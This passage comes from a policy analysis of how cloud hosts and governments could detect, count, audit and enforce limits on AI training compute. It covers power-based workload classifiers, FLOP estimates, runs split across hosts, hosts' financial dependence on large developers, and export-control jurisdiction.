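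Chip readings also pass through software, and a tenant renting a whole cluster controls nearly all of that software and could send the host false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 open-weight language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

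Gargiulo and Kulp added 680 samples of disguised training, using four disguises. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had seen only the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth, again a diluted form of LoRA, between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the brief drop in power during the optimiser update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a 90-day run would take between 125 and 293 days. These results come from one chip and models of at most 21 billion parameters, whereas a frontier run uses thousands of chips.

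A host can also model the permitted work and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it was idle, reading prompts and generating text. A model fitted only to these recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, including disguises that were new to it. On a test day, it detected all 188 short bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held on each of 10,000 chips, the host would face about 27,000 false alarms a day, so it would have to look for patterns across many chips before acting.

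The method depends on accurate reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly during idle periods, which a host would notice. A customer can do more harm by secretly training while the host makes the recordings. In one test, 18 windows (90 seconds) of training were enough to stop the monitor from detecting a training job that ran alongside inference, and the monitor raised no alarm on permitted work. A host should therefore make the recordings with software it has inspected, though this may be hard to arrange with a customer that guards its code.

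Probes on every chip would be expensive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested what a single power meter for a whole data centre could detect. They simulated a site where one job accounted for 90% of peak computing power, and searched for the rise and fall in electricity use with each training step. With at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms on 1% of five-minute observations.

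Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detection method, concealing training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result, so a customer who used it would show greater compute use in the host's billing records.

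The simulation used no measurements from a real data centre with many chips. The method identifies training by its regular rhythm, so it would also flag any other job with a similar rhythm. It seems best suited to a site with one dominant tenant, where the chip readings are least trustworthy.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that classifying a well-resourced state's workloads from outside measurements would be difficult. They thought limiting the network was more promising. A host could connect chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a finished model's text inputs and outputs, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. A host that owns the network can impose this limit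 on any customer who claims only to be running finished models.

None of these methods deals with the exemption for recommender systems. Online shops retrain their recommenders regularly, but the studies sort work only into broad groups such as training, inference and other computing, so a host would give permitted and forbidden training the same label. Kimpson's approach might separate the two if their power patterns differ enough, but nobody in these studies tested this. The November rule avoids the difficulty for other customers because it counts the chips available to a company, whatever the company does with them.

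### How much compute a customer has used

Hosts are on much firmer ground when they count operations. Avellar and Grunewald give the standard formula:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Billing records supply the type of chip, the number of chips and the time. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. For 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the formula gives

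(9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) × 10,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

about three times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

The host often has to estimate utilisation by assuming a standard figure or inferring it from power draw. The estimate makes no difference in this example, since the total would exceed 10^25 at any utilisation above 13%. But it matters for a customer with 3,000 H100s over the same 90 days, whose total is 9.2 × 10^24 at 40% utilisation and 1.2 × 10^25 at 50%. A host that assumes 16-bit training when the customer uses the faster 8-bit format could make a larger error, recording half the true total.

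A host can also compare its count with what the customer says it is training. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use the common estimate that training takes six operations per parameter, which applies to each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A customer that declares a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens should therefore need about

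6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the host has counted 3.1 × 10^25 operations, the customer has used nearly five times as much compute as it declared. Failed runs, experiments or a second model might explain some of the difference. The comparison lets the host ask the customer specifically about that difference.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to rule out a forbidden run without identifying every job. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks part of it, and the data centre then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million H100-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so it would have to account for at least two-thirds of them to rule out such a run. The strongest check would be to rerun parts of the declared jobs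 on machines both sides trust, but such machines hardly exist yet.

Chips could in principle count their own operations. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can interfere with them. Leading chip firms might need between 18 months and four years to develop tamper-resistant meters, which might then take another four years to become widespread.

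### What the records cannot show

A host may know that a customer trained a model on 2,000 chips for a month without knowing whether the model designs vaccines or toxins, since training either could take the same chips, hours and power. Without the customer's code and data, a host also cannot tell whether the customer ran required safety tests, a limit that Heim and colleagues noted for training data. Confidential computing might one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

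Some of the most dangerous uses may also need too little compute for hosts to notice. Avellar and Grunewald concede this about weapons of mass destruction, and they describe checks on compute use as one layer of enforcement, not the main protection against the most determined adversaries.

Thresholds for training compute also miss improvements that developers make to a model's performance without further training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, call these improvements "non-model gains". The most important gain here comes from using more compute per answer, for example by having the model produce many attempts and combine them. With one such technique, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several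 tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

A customer could therefore take a freely available model whose training no host observed and get results that one would not predict from its training compute. A model with 4 billion parameters fits on one H100. Software around the model, such as tools that let it search and test code, can add abilities at little cost.

The argument is a stronger objection to limits on training than to limits on capacity. Running a model at length also takes chips, and the TPP limit counts chips whether they are used to train a model or to run it. Goemans and colleagues themselves want to keep controls on models and add others, including oversight through cloud providers. Still, an evader who needs strong performance on only one narrow task may never rent enough chips to reach any threshold.

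### Work divided among hosts

Each host can count only the compute used on its own machines. Seferis and Fist use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or disguising work to avoid a rule. A customer can split a training run in sequence, by moving the partly trained model from one host to the next, or in parallel, by training at several hosts at once and periodically combining the results. The table shows both methods applied to the run of 10,000 H100s for 90 days, assuming utilisation stays at 40%.

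| How the customer divides the run | FLOP at each host | TPP at each host | Over 10^25 FLOP? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One host: 10,000 chips for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | 158 million | Yes | Yes |
| Four hosts in turn: 10,000 chips for 22.5 days each | 7.7 × 10^24 | 158 million | No | Yes |
| Twenty hosts at once: 500 chips each for 90 days | 1.5 × 10^24 | 7.9 million | No | No |

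Splitting the run across hosts in sequence evades a limit on total operations, and each host's share stays below the 80% warning threshold in Egan and Heim's scheme. It does not evade a limit on capacity, since each host still supplies 10,000 chips. Seferis and Fist consider it the simplest method for an evader because the technical work hardly changes. It leaves traces, such as a very large upload when the job starts and a very large download when it ends, but a lawful customer that moves to a cheaper host leaves the same traces.

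Splitting in parallel avoids both limits but is harder, because the sites have to keep exchanging data. Newer methods need far less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the developers of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised the sites only once every 38 minutes, and that an evader could lengthen the interval to blur any pattern. A host might notice regular exchanges with the same outside addresses, but it would struggle to interpret them without information from the other hosts.

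Seferis and Fist cite early experiments that used only four servers with eight H100s each, and they considered it unknown whether such methods would work for frontier models. Splitting a run across twenty sites with 500 chips each would probably lose some efficiency. Scher and Thiergart expect a ban on large runs to push violators towards this kind of arrangement, and conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

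Seferis and Fist nevertheless argue that hosts can probably detect divided work. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run, and that these providers record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic, verify their customers, and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. They also assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. Their proposed method classifies each job, then looks for connected jobs within and across providers. They count the method as a success even if evasion remains possible, as long as it takes three years or more, because the leading models will have advanced by then.

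Seferis and Fist argue from scenarios, not an experiment, and two steps in their argument look weak. First, fewer than ten providers may be able to host a whole frontier run, but an evader who splits the run into parallel parts needs only hosts with a few hundred chips each, and there are many more of those. Second, most of the reporting system does not exist, as they acknowledge.

In the United States, customer checks and reports to the government remain voluntary (CNAS, June 2026), and the November rule does not cover data centres inside the country. Even if the five largest American cloud providers all signed commitments, a customer could split its work among smaller providers that had not. Only a domestic law or a chip supplier's contract terms could bind those smaller providers.

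A similar gap exists within a single host when a reseller has no flow-down clause, because the host cannot tell whether the reseller's chips serve one tenant or sixty.

Hosts would close part of the gap by sharing information. Avellar and Grunewald propose a platform like the ones banks use to exchange signs of fraud, and Seferis and Fist suggest that hosts report coded customer identifiers in place of legal names. Shared alerts would also stop a customer rejected by one host from applying to the next. But coded identifiers help only if the customer uses the same identity everywhere. If it rents from twenty hosts through twenty shell companies, the platform will show twenty unrelated customers. To link them, hosts would have to compare owners, payment accounts, login addresses and the outside addresses with which the chips exchange data. Weak identity checks therefore make a customer's total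 count of operations less reliable, even if each host's own count is accurate.

### Auditing the compute supplied

Under all these arrangements, someone outside the host has to check its figures. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits" to do this. The host gathers its allocation logs, billing records and any utilisation or power readings for each customer, and calculates the customer's total with the formula above. It then checks the sum of all jobs against the chip-hours it billed. Twice a year it sends the totals and supporting records to BIS or an accredited auditor. To limit the burden, the audits could cover only customers in high-risk countries who use more than a set number of chip-hours per quarter.

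Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits "medium" for effectiveness and describe them as "relatively invasive" and as "novel", because no export control system uses them yet. They also give a "medium" rating to audits of customer checks, in which an outsider examines whether a company really investigated its buyers. A company can undermine an audit of its customer checks by not reporting that a customer has crossed the threshold, so Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS compare the reports with licences and shipping records.

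The proposal needs some changes to fit current law. Avellar and Grunewald wrote when BIS did not directly regulate cloud access, and had in mind a possible limit on total FLOP. The November rule limits TPP, so an audit would also have to establish the largest number of chips a customer held at any one time. A customer that rents 2,000 H100s for a single week uses less than 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a small total, but has 31.7 million TPP during the rental. Reports twice a year would also often come too late. A customer that starts a 90-day run just after one report will finish about three months before the next, and will have copied the model elsewhere by then. For the largest customers, monthly or weekly reports would deter more.

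BIS could not do this work alone. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for the 2027 financial year would fully close the gap. They therefore propose using private auditors whom BIS would accredit, but no accreditation system exists yet.

An auditor who sees only the host's own records may not notice that they are false and that the host keeps a second, accurate set. The site's electricity use provides an independent check. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts. If the records show 4,000 of those chips idle while the site draws the full 14 megawatts, the auditor has reason to doubt the records.

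Auditors also need to confirm how many working chips are in the building, and a determined host can deceive them about that too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the identity of everyone they meet and to test whether the machines run.

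## Whether a host will act against a paying customer

Even when its records clearly show a violation, a host that acts against a customer loses that customer's payments, at least for a while. If the customer rents a few hundred chips, a bond of ordinary size can outweigh that loss. But the developers able to train the most advanced models are far bigger customers, and some hosts also own shares in them.

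### Dependence on a few developers

Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that it had contracts for $678 billion of future commercial revenue. The total had grown by 84% in a year, but by only 25% without OpenAI, so OpenAI's share was at least 32%. The total a year earlier was $368 billion, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. If none of that came from OpenAI, the other customers' contracts grew to 1.25 × 368 = $460 billion, which leaves $218 billion for OpenAI. If OpenAI already had some of the earlier contracts, its share in 2026 was higher. OpenAI's share had been 45% two quarters earlier, according to Statementdog's call transcript, *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

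Microsoft depends much less on OpenAI for its current revenue. The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming* cites disclosed revenue of $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft could lose that revenue and remain very profitable.

Oracle's dependence on OpenAI is harder to measure. Oracle reported $638 billion of contracted revenue at the end of May 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. News reports attribute roughly $300 billion of this, or about 47%, to OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Oracle, Adding It Up*, could not find that figure in Oracle's filings or either company's statements. The filings show that no customer supplied as much as 10% of Oracle's revenue in any of the past three years. But they also mention a contract that should bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, compared with Oracle's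 total revenue of $67 billion in fiscal 2026.

CoreWeave specialises in renting out AI chips and has less other business to fall back on. CoreWeave (2026) reported $132.5 billion of contracted revenue at the end of September. According to Alpha Spread, the largest customer's share of CoreWeave's contracted revenue fell from 85% to at most 35% during 2025. Meta and OpenAI are now among the biggest customers. In 2025, Meta agreed to pay up to $14.2 billion, according to a company release on Business Wire. In March 2026, it agreed to pay a further $21 billion, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Doubles Revenue to $2.1B as AI Cloud Backlog Nears $100B*. Those two deals equal about 27% of the September total. OpenAI's commitments of up to $22.4 billion, which the 2025 release also mentions, equal about 17%. Both percentages are rough, because CoreWeave has already delivered some of this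 computing and may have signed other deals with the same customers.

CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million on revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, before $846 million of interest. Its chips and buildings cost nearly the same whether or not anyone rents them, so losing a customer that supplies 6% of revenue would wipe out the operating profit. CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026) puts the company's debt at $46.9 billion and quotes its chief executive as saying that customer contracts give lenders "something concrete to lend against". Cutting off a large customer would therefore reduce CoreWeave's income and weaken the basis for its loans. A commitment from a host like this is doubtful unless its lenders have agreed to it.

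### What a cut-off would cost Microsoft

A host will act if the penalty for inaction, multiplied by the chance of discovery, exceeds the revenue it would lose by acting. OpenAI's payments of $24.1 billion a year are about $66 million a day. The table applies this condition to four possible responses, assuming a 50% chance of discovery. It counts the whole $24.1 billion as rent for computing, although part of it is a share of OpenAI's revenue.

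| Microsoft's response | Revenue lost | Penalty needed to make acting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a tenth of OpenAI's computing for ten days | $66 million | Over $132 million |
| Suspend all of it, with the chips idle for 30 days before others rent them | $2.0 billion | Over $4.0 billion |
| Suspend all of it, with the chips idle for 90 days | $5.9 billion | Over $11.9 billion |
| Lose OpenAI permanently and recover 90% of the $218 billion from other customers | $21.8 billion | Over $43.6 billion |

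The last penalty is about a third of Microsoft's profit for the year. A contract is unlikely to include such a sum, and few customers would believe a government that threatened to collect it. An ordinary commercial agreement could include the first penalty. A promise to suspend one project for ten days is therefore much easier to believe than a promise to expel the developer, even though expulsion sounds tougher.

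The table also shows that a host's loss from acting depends heavily on whether it can find other tenants. In July 2026 Microsoft said that demand for its cloud exceeded its capacity, so it could probably refill the empty machines quickly. In a slump, it would lose far more. Hosts may therefore enforce rules readily while chips are scarce but become lenient when demand falls.

Some of Oracle's newer contracts complicate this calculation. Oracle says most of the increase in its contracted revenue over two recent quarters came from large AI contracts in which the customer either prepaid for the chips or supplied them. If Oracle suspended a customer that supplied its own chips, it could not rent those chips to anyone else, so it would earn nothing from the space and power unless the customer kept paying. If the customer prepaid, Oracle already has the money, and the cost of acting depends on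 whether the contract requires a refund.

Contracts could remove much of the host's loss by requiring a violator to keep paying during a suspension. Large developers already accept similar terms. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computing power. If that duty also applied when the developer's own violation caused the suspension, the host would lose little by acting, though a developer without computing power might soon run out of money and stop paying.

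### Shares, chip supply and reputation

Microsoft owns about 25% of OpenAI, so every $100 billion fall in OpenAI's value costs it about $25 billion on paper. A well-publicised cut-off of service could easily cause a fall of that size. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion in September 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). At that valuation, Amazon's stake of roughly 9% would be worth about $180 billion, more than the minimum Anthropic has agreed to spend with Amazon through 2036. Anthropic later lowered its target, but Amazon's possible loss as a shareholder is still comparable to its possible loss of cloud revenue.

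The hosts also sell the developers' models. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Reuters estimates that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar from such sales in 2025. If a host stops the computers that run a model, it loses this commission and annoys its own customers who use the model through their cloud accounts.

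A host may also gain by hurting a developer. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they could favour their own models. Google could profit from an excuse to interrupt a rival's training run. A commitment must therefore guard against bad-faith accusations as well as violations the host ignores, and an independent examiner protects against both.

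Losing access to future chips is probably the penalty most likely to deter a growing host. CoreWeave's capital spending was $14.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it cannot grow without Nvidia's products. But Nvidia is an investor in CoreWeave, so refusing to supply it would lose Nvidia a large buyer and reduce the value of its CoreWeave shares. Relying on Nvidia to punish CoreWeave would therefore only move the conflict of interest from the host to its supplier. The export agency has no such financial stake, although it has a political interest in the success of American AI companies.

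A host that keeps serving a notorious customer may damage its reputation and lose staff, sales and political support, but suspending customers too readily will worry hospitals, banks and other businesses that need reliable service. Outsiders rarely learn of a compute violation, so the host will usually be more concerned about seeming unreliable until a journalist or an employee makes the violation public.

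### Three cut-offs that became public

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it hired an outside law firm to investigate. On 25 September, 50 days after the report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that this evidence came from Microsoft's business records rather than the customer's files.

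This is good evidence that a large host will act against a government customer over how it uses the host's services, but it also shows how much pressure that can take. Microsoft's earlier inquiry had not led to a suspension, and employees had been protesting for months. The action was also narrow and slow. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry, and the *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article, well before the suspension. A developer with the same warning could copy a half-trained model, which is much smaller, to another host.

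Microsoft acted much faster against Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds about 49%. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and around 22 July Microsoft suspended the refiner's access to email and the Teams messaging service. Nayara said it had paid for its licences in full and received no warning, and it sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, and the dispute led to complaints about India's reliance on foreign technology.

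Microsoft didn't need to investigate in this case because an official list named the customer. When there is a clear legal trigger and the revenue is small, a host may suspend first and examine the details later. But the suspension ended after about a week, once a court and the customer's home country became involved. Briefly losing a training cluster is also less disruptive than briefly losing office software. A refinery stops working normally within hours of losing its email, while a developer that gets its chips back after eight days has lost only eight days of training.

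Amazon acted even faster against Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend service the following night. It cited 98 examples of posts encouraging violence that it had reported to Parler over several weeks, and said that Parler had no effective way to remove such material. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused on 21 January to order Amazon to restore service. Parler came back online in mid-February with another host.

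The Parler case shows that a host can shut down a customer in about a day and win the first court ruling when its contract permits immediate suspension. But Amazon had known about the posts for weeks and acted only after the attack on the Capitol made them a national issue. Apple and Google removed Parler's app at about the same time, which reduced the risk of acting. Parler was also tiny compared with Amazon's other cloud customers. It was offline for five weeks, which suggests that even an ordinary website can struggle to replace a host quickly. A developer that needs thousands of linked chips would have fewer alternative hosts.

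None of the three customers supplied a large share of its host's income, and none was training an AI model. In each case, outsiders could see either the offence or the customer's name on a sanctions list, whereas the host may be the only company besides the customer that knows about an oversized training run. The cases are therefore evidence that hosts sometimes act against paying customers, but they give very little evidence of what Microsoft would do to OpenAI, or CoreWeave to Meta. All three cases also became public. Hosts close many accounts for fraud or spam without publicity, and outsiders can't count the violations that hosts chose to overlook.

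### When the host is the developer

Google, Meta and xAI train models in data centres that they run themselves. Microsoft also develops models, and in October 2026 it told investors that it had finished the main training stage of one called MAI-Base-2 (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). When the host is also the developer, a promise to cut off the customer is nearly meaningless, because the company would be suspending its own research.

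A self-hosting developer also has different incentives, which make its commitment worth little without inspection. It knows what it is running, so it needs no monitoring to discover a violation, and it keeps whatever the forbidden work earns. It will obey only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance that an outsider finds out, exceeds that gain. If a model would be worth $5 billion and the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $25 billion. If inspections raise the chance to 80%, the penalty has to exceed only $6.25 billion.

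A commitment can still require steps that make the company easier to inspect:

- The company tells a named authority before it allots more than a stated amount of computing to one project.
- The team that allots chips keeps logs that the research team cannot alter, and reports to the board instead of the head of research.
- The software that schedules jobs refuses any run above the limit until two people approve it, one of whom works for an outside examiner.
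- Employees may report violations to the authority without losing their jobs or shares.

An executive who wants to break the rule could get around each of these steps, but more people would have to keep quiet. The steps also produce records, and it is often easier to prove that a record is false than that a forbidden training run took place.

The company cannot credibly check the rest itself. Outsiders have to count its chips, confirm it has declared every site, compare declared jobs with the electricity the site consumes, and decide whether an unexplained run was a violation. Site-wide power readings suit a developer's own data centre, where one job often dominates. An inspector who finds a violation also needs a sanction that does not depend on the company, such as a fine, a forfeited bond or a halt to chip deliveries.

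Developers have accepted some outside scrutiny. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as promising to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. On his reading, Anthropic also holds that the whole industry must take any further steps to slow AI development together. Evaluators could inspect compute use as well as models if their terms gave them access to scheduling logs and power readings. But a company that invites its own evaluators can also dismiss them, unless it has promised a third party to let them stay.

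Part-owned developers fall between an ordinary customer and an in-house laboratory. Microsoft does not run OpenAI, and OpenAI could take a dispute to court. OpenAI also rents from CoreWeave and has joint data centre projects with Oracle, while Anthropic uses Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A host that acts alone against either developer bears the whole cost and removes only part of the developer's computing power, so it has good reason to wait for another host to go first. A joint commitment would help, because a single finding by the examiner would oblige every host to suspend the developer on the same day. But rival companies that agree to refuse the same customer might break competition law, so a joint commitment would probably need explicit permission from a legislature.

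### The record of voluntary promises

Beginning in July 2023, sixteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models before release and to protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight promises. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, while the average was little more than 50%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

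The scores measure disclosure, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its models. Companies have reasons to keep security measures secret, but when they do, outsiders can't tell whether they have kept their promises. The scores also vary widely, and a customer can seek out the most lenient host.

None of the eight promises covered customers who rent computing power. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026 does not cover them either. In it, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and other large companies promised to pay for the electricity and grid connections their data centres need, so that households would not have to. This pledge is easier to monitor than most AI promises, because utilities send bills and state regulators set prices. The pledge itself gives households no right to compensation if a company fails to pay its share. Its effect will depend on whether utilities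 and regulators write the promise into binding contracts and tariffs. It is too recent to show whether companies will honour it when it becomes expensive.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The reported terms include no rules for customers who rent compute, such as identity checks, usage limits or cut-offs. The accord also leaves out most of the largest American hosts, including Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

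The accord could be more useful for companies that host themselves, because they lack an external auditor. Its value will depend on details such as who chooses the auditor, whether the auditor may see how the company uses its chips, and who receives a bad report. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the agreement has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That displeasure may hurt firms that need permits and government contracts, but a president can decide at any time not to penalize them.

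This record gives little reason to trust an unenforced promise to suspend a major customer. Some companies do keep voluntary promises, and a pledge can spread good practice. But the pledges so far have mostly asked companies to do things that were fairly cheap or that they already had reasons to do. Cutting off a customer worth billions of dollars would be expensive, and a host would have no reason to do it apart from the pledge.

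### Cutting off too many customers

Hosts may also make the opposite mistake and reject lawful customers to avoid trouble. Banks have often done this under anti-money-laundering law by dropping a whole class of customers instead of judging each one, a practice known as de-risking. In a 2018 report, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk over the previous three years. About the same share had limited or refused accounts for types of customer they considered risky, such as businesses that handle a lot of cash.

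These figures count banks that closed any account for this reason, so they do not measure how many innocent customers suffered, and some of the closed accounts doubtless belonged to criminals. Still, the figures show that penalties can change the behaviour of nearly a whole industry, which undermines the view that companies always put revenue first.

Excessive penalties can also make reports less useful. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled banks that face fines for failing to report suspicious payments. As the fines rise, banks report more harmless payments to protect themselves, until investigators can no longer pick out the important cases. Hosts facing heavy fines for missed violations could similarly alert the government to every customer with an unusual training job or a foreign shareholder.

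Over-compliance affects some customers more than others. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) found that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop customers. Banks dropped small charities and money-transfer firms that earned them too little to justify careful checks, but profitable misconduct still got through. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after one criminal group had moved more than $470 million through its branches.

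A simple example shows why hosts might follow the same pattern. Suppose a host earns $200,000 a year from a small foreign start-up and $50 million from a large developer. It thinks each has a 1% chance of breaking the rule. The authorities would discover half of all violations and fine the host $60 million for each one they discovered. The expected penalty for either customer is 0.01 × 0.5 × $60 million = $300,000. The host drops the start-up, which earns it less than the expected penalty, and keeps the developer, even though a violation by the developer would probably be far more serious.

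If the host instead pays a penalty only when it skips a required check or ignores what it finds, it can keep both customers. A thorough check of the start-up might cost $50,000, leaving the host a profit of $150,000, and it would owe nothing for an honest mistake. A penalty that grows with the value of the customer's contract would also give the host more reason to act against the developer.

Chip sellers have reportedly demanded that newer cloud companies exclude all Chinese customers, which is an early sign of over-compliance in AI hosting. A host's agreement to do this is weak evidence that it would suspend its largest American customer. To distinguish caution from real enforcement, an auditor would need to sort the host's refusals, suspensions and dismissed alerts by how much each customer pays.

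## Host states, sovereignty and conflicting laws

A host willing to suspend a customer still has to obey the country where its data centre is located. That country, the host state, can order the suspension itself, leave the decision to the host, or forbid it. It can also keep foreign officials out of the building. A government that wants its compute rules to work abroad therefore has to bargain with host states as well as hosts.

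### Three powers and the consent they need

International law often lets a state apply its rules to conduct abroad, but the state may not enforce them on another state's territory without permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this principle in the *Lotus* case in 1927. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore declare that a data centre in Johor needs a licence, but it cannot send officers there to enforce the requirement without Malaysia's permission.

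Official inspections almost always need the host state's consent, and an invitation from the company may not be enough. Swiss law makes it a crime to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without authorisation. China lets US officials visit importers only through its commerce ministry. A private auditor who enters under a contract usually faces less legal risk, so an inspection clause in a chip purchase contract can sometimes secure access that a government request cannot.

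Whether a company complies with a government's demand for records depends less on where the records are than on whether the company has something to lose in that government's country. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes the US Cloud Act of 2018, which obliges companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to hand over customer information in criminal investigations even if they hold it abroad. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and other countries saw this as an erosion of their data sovereignty. A hosting company with no American business can ignore a US subpoena, so BIS has to make answering its questions a condition of buying chips. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracking chips once a foreign company owns them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments.

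Orders to cut off a customer work in much the same way. If US sanctions forbid Microsoft from serving a customer, its staff can close the customer's account from anywhere, even if the account is hosted in a Dutch data centre. The United States lacks that control over a Malaysian company with Malaysian staff. BIS can impose a civil penalty on the company by itself, but collecting the money requires the company to have assets within US reach, and prosecuting its managers requires extraditing them. The host state could stop the service within a day if its own law allows it.

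Technology can replace some inspections. Avellar and Grunewald describe a check that measures how long a chip takes to respond to trusted servers at known locations. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. They rate this method as highly effective and not invasive. It can show that a chip is still in Johor, but not who is using it. They also suggest asking a host to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, which it cannot do if it has sold them.

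### When a government blocks a check

BIS relies on end-use checks, in which US officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that it has the goods and uses them as promised. If the host state refuses or simply delays, the visit does not happen.

In October 2022 BIS began to penalise companies whose governments obstruct its checks, even if the companies themselves would have welcomed the inspectors. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS asks for it, BIS starts the process of placing the company on its Unverified List, which removes licence exceptions and adds paperwork. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts to move the company to the Entity List, which can cut off nearly all its American supplies.

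The policy soon had its first results. In December 2022, BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List after China's commerce ministry allowed checks, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because their government had not allowed them. China wanted to keep trading, while Russia was already under heavy sanctions and had little more to lose. The policy therefore seems to work on governments that value access to American goods, although other diplomacy may also have influenced China.

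The 120-day timetable suits machine tools better than compute, because a customer with 20,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform about 8 × 10^25 operations in that time, eight times the EU's threshold. The policy allows a host that shelters a violator to be punished, but it will rarely stop a training run.

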